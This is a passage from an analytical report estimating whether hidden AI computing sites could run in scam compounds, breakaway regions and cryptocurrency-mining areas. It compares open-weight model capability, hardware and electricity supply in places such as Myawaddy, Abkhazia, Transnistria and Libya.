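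Nvidia's own figures per megawatt are higher, at 2,600 agents on H200s and 61,400 on GB300s. Given the number of agents per chip, the H200 figure implies about 540 watts per chip, less than the 700 watts the bare chip can draw. Nvidia's figures evidently count only the power the chips used during the test, and leave out the reserve for peaks and the cooling that a whole site needs. Multiplying them by a site's firm power would overstate the number of agents it could run by a factor of about three.

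An assessor can also start with the number of agents and estimate the hardware and power they need. A thousand agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro need three B300 servers and about 60 kilowatts, or about 700 H200s and slightly more than a megawatt. A thousand running Kimi K3 need about 290 GB200s and 720 kilowatts. The 100-kilowatt site could run thousands of agents only with the newest chips and a model smaller than Kimi K3.

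### How far open-weight models trail

A hidden site that downloads its model gets one some months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Raschka compared open-weight and closed models on a common index on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, had 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models.

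Other measurements vary with the method and the subject:

- *General ability.* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.
- *Length of task.* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in how long a task the models can handle.
- *Cyberattack and defence.* Britain's AI security institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months.
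- *Private tests.* *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, compared with four to six on public ones.

The last result suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because some developers tune their models to those tests. All these comparisons also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the same ability in-house earlier. A reasonable working range is that the best downloadable model trails released closed models by three to seven months, with the higher end for cyber work.

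A model that is a few months behind can do much worse on a long task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a multi-step cyber exercise that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The paper notes that the closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance from them. An operator with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards too.

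Open-weight models are nevertheless good enough for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Less hardware for the same ability

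The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's capability index. Nine months later, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 with 35 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the newer model takes up 18 gigabytes instead of 336, so it fits on a single graphics card. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but even if the models are equally capable, the newer one needs about 19 times less memory.

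Larger models show the same trend. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights and performs better than GLM-5.2, which has about 744 billion, according to the cloud provider Vultr. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion weights that ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agent work. The model does worse on difficult science and on recalling facts, so the memory a smaller model can save depends on the task.

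A model can also become more capable without getting larger. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and differs only in its post-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own tests gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks, and GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4%. An operator with a server that can run GLM-5.2 could get that improvement by downloading GLM-5.3.

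Newer chips serve more agents with the same electricity. On SemiAnalysis's benchmark, NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin system as from GB300s, at a high speed per user. SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed the result. A site limited to old chips would miss this gain but still benefit from better models.

The best open-weight models have grown, from one trillion weights in Kimi K2.7 Code to 2.8 trillion in K3. An operator who always wants the strongest model therefore needs more memory than before, although the memory needed for a fixed level of ability falls every few months.

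### Could a hidden site run frontier AI?

With a downloaded model, a hidden site could run something nearly as capable as the best models of three to seven months earlier. It could run today's best closed models only if somebody stole or leaked the weights. Hardware probably wouldn't prevent this, because Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models. If they are right, a stolen copy would, like Kimi K3, need one to eight servers. Protecting the weights therefore matters more here than the size of the site.

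The lag is also a poor measure of danger. An assessor worried about a specific ability, such as writing working software attacks, should estimate when open-weight models will have it. If those models trail the leading companies' models by six months and developers keep publishing weights, a site with a suitable server gets the ability six months after those companies release it, even though the site never catches up.

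## Measure what scam compounds have

One server that runs a strong open-weight model for hundreds of agents draws about 20 kilowatts, including cooling and losses, which an ordinary office building's power connection could supply. The best-documented real enclave is the cluster of scam compounds around Myawaddy, which journalists, activists and satellite analysts have followed for years. They have not measured its computing capacity, so an assessor has to estimate it from buildings, workers and electricity.

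### Size, workforce and protectors

*Scamland Myanmar* (Ruser, 2025), a study for an Australian think tank, mapped 27 compounds in Myawaddy township, most of them with perimeter fences, watchtowers and armed guards. *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (Justice For Myanmar, 2025), an investigation by an activist group, reports that the larger ones cover more than 100 hectares and have dozens of multi-storey buildings. The government's count implies that KK Park, the most notorious compound, had 635 buildings. *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports estimates that tens of thousands of people worked there. *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown* (Kua, Walsh and Lepetit-Chella, 2025) cites a senior Thai police official who put the number in all the border compounds at up to 100,000. Many are trafficking victims. The compounds'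 main protector is the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia which now calls itself the Karen National Army and is allied with Myanmar's army. It owns 20% of the company behind Yatai New City, the main development at Shwe Kokko. Another militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, guards sites further south.

### Where the electricity came from

Three figures for the border's electricity are in circulation, and each covers a different area.

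| Supplier | Area served | Supply | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Myawaddy, Tachileik and Payathonzu | 20.37 megawatts | Cut off on 5 February 2025 |
| Myanmar's national grid | All of Karen State, including Myawaddy | About 20 megawatts in 2019, 58 in 2022 | Falling since 2023 |
| Laos | Tachileik | 30 megawatts | Reduced to 13 in February 2025 |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake. Only two of the five Thai supply points served Myawaddy, according to TNA's *PEA reviews Myanmar power supply*. The Lao figure, from Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025), is for Tachileik, more than 400 kilometres north of Myawaddy.

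The Thai figure of 20.37 megawatts could be either the rated maximum of the lines or the power that customers actually drew. Judging by revenue, it is probably near the average draw. Thailand's provincial utility put its yearly income from the five points at 800 million baht in January 2025 and at 600 million a week later. If customers drew 20.37 megawatts around the clock, they paid 3.4 to 4.5 baht per kilowatt-hour, close to the price within Thailand.

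All three figures are upper limits on the grid power the compounds could have received, because other customers used the same lines. The Thai supply to Tachileik also served about 7,500 homes, five hospitals, 45 schools and 15 army camps, according to Thai PBS World. The Myawaddy contracts also covered the town. Justice For Myanmar could not determine what share of the power reached the compounds, and the Thai utility did not answer its questions.

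The rise in Karen State is more suggestive because it happened while Myanmar's total supply fell by 10% and almost no other area gained. But even if the compounds took the entire increase, it gave them 38 megawatts across dozens of sites. They also had generators, so their total supply could have exceeded any upper bound on their grid power.

Thailand had already cut electricity to Shwe Kokko and the area around KK Park in June 2023, at the Myanmar government's request, so the two best-known compounds were officially getting no Thai power by 2025. But photographs in Khaosod English show Shwe Kokko much darker after the February 2025 cut. Some Thai power had probably still been reaching it through Myawaddy. Operators may instead have switched off lights to save fuel, which Thailand stopped selling on the same day as the cut.

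### What analysts infer from light and satellite images

Some satellites measure how much light each patch of ground gives off at night. Analysts draw a boundary around a compound, follow its brightness over months or years, and compare it with a place that any regional cause should have affected in the same way. Justice For Myanmar used Hpa-an, the capital of Karen State, which became slightly darker while KK Park brightened rapidly from mid-2022. Shwe Kokko brightened steadily from 2019, and the 2023 power cut made little visible difference.

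Daytime images show that Yatai New City and KK Park both grew after Thailand cut their supply. More than a hundred new structures went up at Yatai New City between December 2022 and December 2024, and KK Park gained more than 20 between February and December 2024. Growth continued after the wider cut of 2025. Kinetz reports that C4ADS, an American nonprofit that analyses security data, examined 21 compounds in Myawaddy township and found that 14 had expanded or begun construction that year.

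These methods have limits. Monsoon clouds hide the ground for months, so a growth chart can show a sudden jump when construction was gradual. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show whether a building still stands. Myanmar Witness, a group that investigates abuses using open sources, used them to check that one compound, Apollo Park, was intact in March 2026, but it needed commercial images to identify equipment on a roof (*Scam Compounds in Myanmar*, 2026).

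The bigger problem for detecting AI is that night-time light comes from lamps and signs, so a megawatt of accelerators in a windowless room would add almost nothing to it. The brightness of KK Park is good evidence that its operators found electricity after the 2023 cut, but it can't be used to work out how many megawatts they had or what they used the power for.

### The demolitions and what survives

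Myanmar's army raided KK Park in October 2025 and then began to demolish it. By 13 December the government said it had demolished 413 buildings and would clear the remaining 222. Independent analysts who examined images of the first wave of demolition counted 31 flattened structures and at least 78 with partial damage, many with intact roofs and floors. By July 2026 China's police ministry was reporting more than 630 demolished buildings, according to 中国侨网's *缅甸妙瓦底，拆除77栋电诈网赌建筑* (2026).

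Demolition teams at Shwe Kokko destroyed 77 buildings between 25 May and 26 July 2026, the last of them 17 storeys high. Some scam buildings must still have been standing when officials declared that all of them were gone. In November, state media reported that the teams had by then destroyed 90% of the six-storey scam buildings there and only 30% of the five-storey ones, according to DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026).

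Residents describe a smaller industry that is still operating. In Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings*, one resident said that demolition teams chose empty riverside blocks, already stripped of valuables, and avoided active sites. According to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*, another resident said in July that scams continued in Shwe Kokko and two other places and that a large complex near the border was fully operational.

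Other operators have moved. By November some were travelling to Payathonzu, 231 kilometres south of Myawaddy, and paying soldiers and militiamen at checkpoints on the way. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that at least 25 new compounds had appeared in Myanmar since the previous autumn's crackdown, many far from the Thai border.

Scam companies can survive losing their buildings because they can move nearly everything else by truck. One worker told Kinetz that her company moved dozens of staff, their computers and the Wi-Fi equipment from KK Park to a neighbouring compound. A single AI server could be moved this way, but the operator of a megawatt site would have to abandon its transformers and cooling equipment or spend weeks dismantling them. KK Park was raided about five years after construction began, so an assessor should not assume that a militia's protection will last longer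 than the working life of one set of chips.

### How much power would be left for accelerators

No compound's electricity meter readings are public, so we have to estimate electricity use from the number of workers. The table gives rough assumptions about average use over day and night for people who live and work in air-conditioned buildings in a hot climate.

| Use | Average power per worker |
|---|---|
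| Computer, screen and phones, in use half the day | 50–75 watts |
| Indoor and outdoor lighting | 20–40 watts |
| Air conditioning in offices and dormitories | 100–200 watts |
| Kitchens, water pumps, shops and casinos | 30–85 watts |
| Total | 200–400 watts |

On these assumptions, a compound with 20,000 workers uses 4 to 8 megawatts, and 100,000 workers along the border use 20 to 40. Air conditioning uses about half of that power, and office computers use less than a quarter. The computers have little value for AI because ordinary office machines lack accelerators.

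Floor area gives a rough check on the estimate from the workforce. Ruser found that the built-up area inside the compounds grew by an average of 13.5 acres a month after the 2021 coup, or about 3 million square metres in total by mid-2025. If buildings covered a quarter of that land and had four floors on average, their floor area would also be about 3 million square metres. At 10 watts per square metre, they would use 30 megawatts. Buildings from before the coup would add to this, so the workforce estimate may be somewhat low.

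Either way, the compounds needed about as much power as the grid could give them. The two Thai supply points at Myawaddy provided less than 20.37 megawatts, and all of Karen State got 58 megawatts from the national grid in its best year. There was probably no large surplus, so an operator who wanted to run accelerators would have had to generate more power or take it from the scam business.

The cost of taking it is easy to work out. At 1.5 kilowatts, one H100-equivalent uses as much electricity as four to eight workers.

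| Reference site | Workers who use the same power | Share of a 20,000-worker compound's power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 250–500 | 1–3% |
| 1 megawatt | 2,500–5,000 | 13–25% |
| 20 megawatts | 50,000–100,000 | 2.5–5 times the total |

The smallest site would thus use less power than the margin of uncertainty about a large compound's consumption. If the operator freed a tenth of the compound's power, 400 to 800 kilowatts, it could run about 270 to 530 H100-equivalents. If it emptied the compound and used the same supply entirely for computing, it could run about 2,700 to 5,300, well short of the 13,000 at the largest reference site. A 20-megawatt site would need as much power as several large compounds, all in one place.

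These figures treat the whole supply as firm power, which is generous for a place that has lost its grid connection twice.

An operator might also replace workers with AI agents. A 20-kilowatt server running about 380 agents uses about 53 watts per agent, roughly a quarter of the lowest estimate for a worker. Replacing people with agents could therefore reduce a compound's electricity use, so power alone doesn't explain why compounds wouldn't have their own AI servers.

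### What AI the compounds use

A better explanation is that the compounds can use other people's servers. In June 2026 AP and the American documentary programme Frontline reported that scammers in Southeast Asia used two suites of software built on AI models from American companies, chiefly OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The main article, *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), lists tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers among the evidence. One of the scammers, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, said he chatted with more than 100 people at a time under dozens of false profiles.

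C4ADS analysed the software in *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), which describes a program called KT Smart Translation that translates chats in more than 100 languages and includes a role-play assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A scammer can give the assistant facts about a profession, and it suggests replies that suit the character. The other suite, 007TG, included one program that writes automatic replies on 15 messaging and social media platforms and another, CloudSeven, that lets managers monitor workers.

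All these programs reach their models through APIs, which let one program send requests to another over the internet. The scammer's computer sends text to a company's data center and displays the answer, so the accelerators running the models are in ordinary data centers, in places where governments can enforce the law. A former KK Park worker's account of ChatGPT use in the compound, reported in Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), is consistent with this.

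Di Girolamo could read only the KT and CloudSeven code that runs on the user's computer, and encryption hid most of the automatic-reply program. The code also shows which models a program can call, but not how often anyone calls them. CloudSeven can connect to more than 20 models and providers, including open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Open-weight models can run on a local server, but nothing in the published analysis indicates that anyone at a compound ran them that way.

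A compound's main reason to buy its own AI server would be the risk of losing access to outside providers. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings. A CloudSeven customer could respond to a ban by switching to another provider, which is far easier than buying a server. If every provider shut scammers out, a compound would need only modest hardware to replace them. Suppose 10,000 workers on shift each send one AI-written message of 100 tokens a minute. They would need about 17,000 tokens a second in total, which one server with eight B300s could in principle produce. To handle peaks and read long chats, a large compound might need a few such servers and less than 100 kilowatts of power.

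As of early December 2026, no seizure of AI servers from a scam compound has been publicly confirmed. Reports of raids on the compounds mention computers, phones and satellite internet terminals. In May 2026, an American task force and several technology companies took offline servers and hosting linked to Southeast Asian scam networks, but the published description doesn't mention AI hardware or place the servers in the compounds.

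The lack of any reported seizure of AI servers is only moderate evidence that the compounds had none. Workers told investigators that bosses had warning of raids and moved out in time, according to Myanmar Witness. Myanmar's army also crushed rows of computers with a steamroller instead of preserving them as evidence. The November 2025 raid on Shunda Park is more informative. The Karen National Union, a rebel group opposed to the army, captured the compound and gave Thai investigators 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards. No AI servers appear in that description either, but Shunda Park was one compound out of dozens.

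### Why criminal revenue is a poor guide to technical capacity

Scam compounds can make a lot of money, but their income doesn't show their technical ability. Justice For Myanmar cites a United States Institute of Peace estimate that Shwe Kokko makes $192 million a year in profit. Computing hardware for a 1-megawatt site costs about $21 million at Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a year's profit would buy the hardware for nine such sites at ordinary prices.

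But the compounds earn that money from a simple business. Ruser writes that scamming needs little more than "some computers and an empty office building". The operators bought their AI software from outside companies, and most of their workers type messages from scripts. Kua and colleagues report that some compounds employ well-paid programmers, but that is weak evidence that they could install and repair a cluster of accelerators. The institute's estimate assigns half the profit to Myanmar's army and half to the Border Guard Force, so not all of it is available for investment.

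The error gets worse when someone applies the whole industry's revenue to one enclave, using a figure such as the UN's estimate of $37 billion in losses across the wider region in 2023. Revenue helps an assessor judge whether an operator could afford a given number of chips. Evidence of technical capacity would be a delivery of accelerators, a cooling system sized for servers, or engineers who have run them before. The published record on Myawaddy contains none of these.

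## Measure what cryptocurrency mines in fragile regions have

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest existing parallel to a hidden AI site because they use nearly all their electricity to run computers, whereas scam compounds use most of theirs to house and cool people. A mine's computers earn new coins by guessing numbers until one meets a condition set by the currency's network. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners look for places where it is subsidised or easy to steal, and several of those places are breakaway regions or parts of weak states.

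Most figures for these mines come from officials, who have a reason to exaggerate because they can blame miners for blackouts. News reports also often confuse kilowatts with kilowatt-hours. Dividing the reported figure by the number of machines exposes the worst errors and usually shows which unit the writer meant, since a typical machine draws 2 to 3.5 kilowatts.

### Abkhazia

In late 2024, Abkhazia's energy minister said miners were drawing 40 to 45 megawatts, based on a "stress test" by the power company Chernomorenergo (Alper, *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’*). The Jamestown Foundation's *Occupied Abkhazia Faces Electricity Crisis* gives a similar figure of about one million kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 42 megawatts. JAMnews reports that the head of Chernomorenergo put mining at 350 million kilowatt-hours, which also averages about 40 megawatts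 if he meant a year.

He probably did, because he also said it was more than half of the electricity deficit, and Jamestown puts the yearly deficit at 700–750 million kilowatt-hours. But all three figures may come from the same company's measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A better check is to compare the miners' load with the region's whole consumption. The Enguri dam, Abkhazia's main source of power, generates 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Adding the deficit gives an average demand of about 290 megawatts. The miners' 42 megawatts would be between 14 and 15% of that. Coinlive reports that the minister estimated their share at 10 to 15%.

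Jamestown also writes that illegal mines take nearly 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours of the dam's output. An assessor should discard this figure because, over a year, it would average 183 megawatts, more than four times the same article's figure for daily use.

The 42 megawatts was spread across many small mines. In JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*, a resident of the capital, Sukhumi, describes the single 3.5-kilowatt machine that police confiscated from his balcony. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* reports that police found 49 machines in a village barn, drawing about 162 kilowatts through an illegally connected industrial transformer. At the barn's average of 3.3 kilowatts per machine, the whole region would have had about 13,000 machines.

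JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia* describes a farm of 171 machines in a Sukhumi car repair shop, which would have drawn about 560 kilowatts at the same rate. JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia* describes a farm of either 108 or 500 machines, depending on the account, which would have drawn about 0.4 or 1.7 megawatts. The interior minister says that owners divide large farms on paper to escape criminal charges, so some may be missing from the official record.

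None of this power was firm. During the shortage of late 2024, Abkhazia had only 4 hours and 40 minutes of electricity during the day, and its night supply depended on small purchases from Russia. On 24 July 2026, an accident at the dam blacked out the whole territory for more than three hours, according to Отраднов (2026), in *Минэнерго*.

Mining has probably shrunk since the stress test, so the 40–45 megawatts of 2024 are best treated as an upper limit for today. Abkhazia has banned the import and use of mining machines until the end of 2026. In Апсныпресс's *«Черноморэнерго» наводит порядок в сетях Абхазии* (2026), Chernomorenergo says that new meters have cut the load on its rebuilt networks by 30–40%, but it does not say how much of that was mining. Police still find mines, including one with 45 machines at a private house, according to Апсныпресс's *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе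 Пакуашь* (2026).

### Transnistria

Transnistria broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s. Unlike Abkhazia, it could offer miners electricity from a large power station with almost free fuel. Russia's Gazprom supplied the gas and added the bill to a debt that nobody expected Transnistria to repay, according to RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a December 2024 commentary. The power station, MGRES, is rated at 2,500 megawatts. The authorities legalised mining in 2018 and opened a technology park that offered electricity at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

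RUSI cites one operator, Goweb International, which advertised a mining capacity of "40 MWh", equal to six or eight mining farms or to 180,000–200,000 households. If the company meant megawatts, each household would use a realistic average of about 200 watts. Each farm would then draw 5 to 7 megawatts, several times as much as the largest known Abkhaz mine. No published measurement confirms the advertised capacity.

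The free gas stopped on 1 January 2025, when Ukraine ended the transit of Russian gas, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. Transnistria's authorities had invited the miners, but homes and factories now needed the power. Mihalache reports in *Break-away Transnistrian region halts crypto mining amid energy crisis* that the authorities repealed the mining law to save electricity and that the farms had to close.

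Russia went on paying for smaller deliveries through intermediaries, but the deliveries have failed repeatedly. OSW's *Transnistrian gas crisis as Moscow’s political tool* (2025) describes the shortage of November 2025, when Russia fell behind on payments. Deliveries dropped from 3 million cubic metres a day to less than 1.9 million, the region's steelworks stopped, and MGRES switched to its limited stock of coal.

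The power station's rated capacity is a poor guide to what it can supply in such conditions. A cubic metre of gas contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and an old power station turns roughly a third of that into electricity. Even if MGRES burned the entire normal daily delivery of 3 million cubic metres, it would average about 420 megawatts, a sixth of its rating. With the reduced delivery it would average about 260 megawatts, and heating and industry need gas as well.

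The station switched to coal again in March 2026, when the war in the Middle East disrupted deliveries and payments, according to Interfax's *Gas supplies to Transdniestria fall to critical level* (2026). PRO TV Chișinău's *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune* (2026) reports two more switches in November 2026. A mine that reopened there would have faced four such emergencies in about a year.

### Libya

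Libya has a recognised government, but militias control much of the country. Its prime minister has said that illegal mining wastes 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts "per operation", according to The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025). The same article gives an estimate of 0.855 terawatt-hours a year for all mining in the country, or 2% of national electricity output. That averages 98 megawatts, so the prime minister's figure for one operation is 10 to 15 times the estimate for the whole country.

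Two checks support the lower figure. If mining takes 2% of output, Libya generates about 43 terawatt-hours a year. A mine drawing 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts around the clock would use 9 to 13 terawatt-hours a year, or 20–31% of that total.

The other check uses Libya's share of world mining. Yousef's *Blame It on the Bitcoin* reports that Libyans mined about 0.6% of all Bitcoin in 2021 and that the whole network uses an estimated 97 terawatt-hours a year. A 0.6% share of that would be an average of 66 megawatts. The prime minister's single operation would account for 9–14% of the whole network. The plausible range for Libya around 2021 is therefore 65 to 100 megawatts.

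Libya may have had more mines later. In a 2023 raid, security forces reportedly seized 100,000 machines. At the Abkhaz rate, these would have drawn 330 megawatts, three times the estimate for the whole country. Either mining had grown fast, many of the machines were old or switched off, or somebody inflated the count. Even 330 megawatts is far below the official claim. A Benghazi mine that authorities raided in April 2024 had just over 1,000 machines and drew about 3 megawatts.

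*Libya's crypto boom goes underground*, an opinion piece in Libyan Express, cites unnamed sources who say armed groups in eastern and southern Libya give mines secure premises, electricity and internet access for a share of the profits. The account is plausible but thinly sourced, and the piece repeats the 1,000–1,500 megawatt figure as the power draw of individual sites. Such protection has limits, since Benghazi is itself in the east. In western Libya, a court sentenced nine people to three years in prison in November 2025 for running a mine inside a steel factory.

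### Iran, Ethiopia and occupied Donbas

Stronger states host far more mining. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports an estimate from Iran's power company that legal and illegal mining together use nearly 2,000 megawatts, about 5% of national consumption. This implies that national consumption averages about 40,000 megawatts, which is consistent with peak demand above 70,000.

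The company's other evidence comes from an internet outage during the conflict with Israel in 2025. Electricity consumption fell by 2,400 megawatts, which the company attributed to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down. That gives a realistic 2.7 kilowatts per machine, but the company may have calculated the number of machines from the fall in consumption. Offices and shops presumably used less power in wartime too, so mining probably accounted for less than 2,400 megawatts.

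Iran's total is nearly 50 times Abkhazia's because its grid is much larger. Iran is also a strong state, whose police have seized more than 250,000 machines, so its total doesn't show how much a militia enclave could host.

Ethiopia shows how much power miners can get with a contract. Before a drought in 2026, mines took almost a third of the grid's 9,730 megawatts, according to InternetUA's *31 криптоферма залишилася без колишніх обсягів енергії* (2026). That averaged about 100 megawatts for each of the 31 companies operating, far more than any known mine in Abkhazia or Libya used. The state utility then cut their supply in steps to 23%, although miners had provided 35% of its revenue the year before.

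Evidence from war zones is poorer. In Russian-occupied Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, unnamed sources told RUSI that Russia's security service protects a mine at a Donetsk metals plant and at least one other. RUSI gives no power figure for either. Russia has also banned mining in some of the Ukrainian territory it occupies because electricity is short, according to The Block's *Russian decree bans crypto mining across Moscow region through 2032*. A mine there therefore depends on a powerful state's permission.

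### Why mining hardware is a poor guide to AI hardware

A site that can run thousands of mining machines can't necessarily run AI. Most of these machines have chips that perform only the calculation their currency requires. They can't do the arithmetic of an AI model and have no memory to hold its weights. Graphics cards, which miners used for Ethereum until it stopped relying on mining in 2022, are a partial exception. One of these cards can run a small model, but not the strongest open-weight ones.

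Mining also suits bad conditions unusually well. Each guess is independent of the last, so a miner loses only the income from the hours when the power is out. A power cut also erases a training run's work since its last save and stops an agent mid-task. If one machine in a thousand fails, a mine loses a thousandth of its income, but a model held on eight accelerators stops when any one of them fails, until somebody replaces the part or moves the model to another server.

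Mining machines can run in hot, dusty rooms with little more than fans for cooling, though Iranian fire departments have reported fires that started in cryptocurrency mines. The machines exchange little data with the network, so a slow connection is enough.

The largest difference is the price of the hardware. The machine on the Sukhumi balcony cost $1,500, or about $430 per kilowatt. At Epoch AI's price, AI hardware costs about $30,000 per kilowatt of server power, or 70 times as much. An AI operator would therefore lose much more in a raid. The 49 machines in the barn would have cost about $74,000 at the balcony machine's price. AI servers using the same 162 kilowatts, including the power for cooling and electrical losses, would have cost about $3.5 million.

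It also changes the value of cheap electricity. Yousef gives prices of 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in Libya and 16 cents on average in the United States. The table shows how this difference affects one mining machine and one H100-equivalent, assuming both run all year.

| | Mining machine | H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including overhead for AI | 3.5 kilowatts | 1.5 kilowatts |
| Price of the hardware | $1,500 | about $32,000 |
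| Electricity for a year in Libya | about $120 | about $50 |
| Electricity for a year at the US average | about $4,900 | about $2,100 |
| Saving in Libya as a share of the hardware price | about 320% a year | about 6% a year |

Moving from an average American site to Libya saves a miner more than three times the price of the machine every year. The same move saves an AI operator about 6% of the price of the hardware, which a few weeks of outages would cancel out. The Benghazi mine reportedly earned $45,000 a month, or about 2 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used, so it would have lost money even at Transnistria's tariff. Because miners need nearly free power and AI operators don't, a boom in mining is weak evidence that AI will follow.

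### What a mine could lend to an AI site

A mine's land, buildings and transformers would still be useful, as would its arrangement with whoever protects the site. The electricians, the guards and the technicians used to replacing faulty machines could stay, but the operator would have to look outside the mine's staff for people who can run a cluster of accelerators.

The electrical connection is probably worth the most, because it takes the longest to obtain. The table converts the power of known mines into H100-equivalents at 1.5 kilowatts each. It uses an assumed 3.3 kilowatts per mining machine where only the number of machines is known, and an assumed 3 megawatts for Benghazi.

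| Mine | Power | H100-equivalents the same power could run |
|---|---|---|
| Village barn, Abkhazia | 162 kilowatts | about 110 |
| Car repair shop, Abkhazia | about 560 kilowatts | about 380 |
| Largest reported farm, Abkhazia | 0.4–1.7 megawatts | 240–1,100 |
| Benghazi, Libya | about 3 megawatts | about 2,000 |
| One Transnistrian farm, by Goweb's comparison | 5–7 megawatts | 3,300–4,400 |
| Average contracted mine, Ethiopia | about 100 megawatts | about 67,000 |

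Mines in ungoverned territory have drawn as much power as the 100-kilowatt and 1-megawatt reference sites, at least when the grid was working. The 20-megawatt site has no counterpart there. Abkhazia's miners together used twice that much, but no single mine known there came near it, and combining hundreds of small mines in barns and on balconies would not produce one 20-megawatt connection. Of the mines in the table, only Ethiopia's reach that size, and they depend on contracts with a state utility.

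### Converting a mine

Commercial mining companies have shown that mining sites can be converted to AI computing. In June 2024 Core Scientific, an American miner, agreed to convert about 200 megawatts of its sites for CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators. The companies expected the conversion to cost about $300 million, or $1.5 million per megawatt, excluding chips. They planned to begin in the second half of 2024 and have the sites running in the first half of 2025. A larger conversion for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, later fell months behind schedule. Other miners have put up new buildings next to their old ones, at several times the cost per megawatt.

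Converting a mine keeps the land and the substation but replaces most of the building's interior, including the cooling and network, and adds backup power. At Core Scientific's rate, preparing the 20-megawatt site for 14.3 megawatts of computers would cost about $21 million, roughly 5% of the price of the hardware to fill it. A militia's site would cost more because specialised contractors and equipment would be harder to bring in. Even at several times the price, though, the conversion would cost much less than the chips. An existing mine therefore saves an operator time, because it already has a power connection, but it doesn't reduce the total cost much.

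A small mining site would need little conversion to host AI servers. One server with eight B300s draws 20 kilowatts, about as much as six mining machines. The transformer at the Abkhaz barn could have supplied eight such servers. They would need a clean, cooled room and batteries to cover short power cuts, but this work would cost little compared with the $3.5 million for the servers.

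## Test the power supply: weak grids, diesel, solar and gas

A transformer like the one at the Abkhaz barn is useful only while the grid supplying it works. An assessor who finds a connection must still estimate how much power it delivers at each hour and how the operator could fill the gaps. The realistic sources are the national grid, diesel generators, solar panels with batteries, and gas that oil companies would otherwise burn off.

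### How much weak grids generate

Even a failing national grid generates far more power than a hidden site needs. The table compares six supplies with the largest reference site and with a 1,000-megawatt AI campus, which would be somewhat smaller than Colossus 2.

| Grid | Power available | Share a 20-megawatt site would take | Share a 1,000-megawatt campus would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | up to 9,730 megawatts | at least 0.2% | at least 10% |
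| Libya | about 4,900 megawatts | 0.4% | 20% |
| Myanmar, 2022/23 | about 2,300 megawatts | 0.9% | 43% |
| Transnistria | 260–420 megawatts | 5–8% | 2.4–3.8 times the total |
| Abkhazia, from the Enguri dam | about 205 megawatts | 10% | 4.9 times the total |
| Karen State, from Myanmar's grid, 2022 | 58 megawatts | 34% | 17 times the total |

The figures for Libya, Myanmar and Abkhazia are annual averages. Libya's is the roughest because it relies on an estimate that cryptocurrency mines use 2% of national output. Ethiopia's is a rated maximum, so the real supply is lower. The 1-megawatt site would use less than 2% of the supply even in Karen State. Total generation therefore rules out a frontier campus in the breakaway regions, but it doesn't rule out any of the reference sites.

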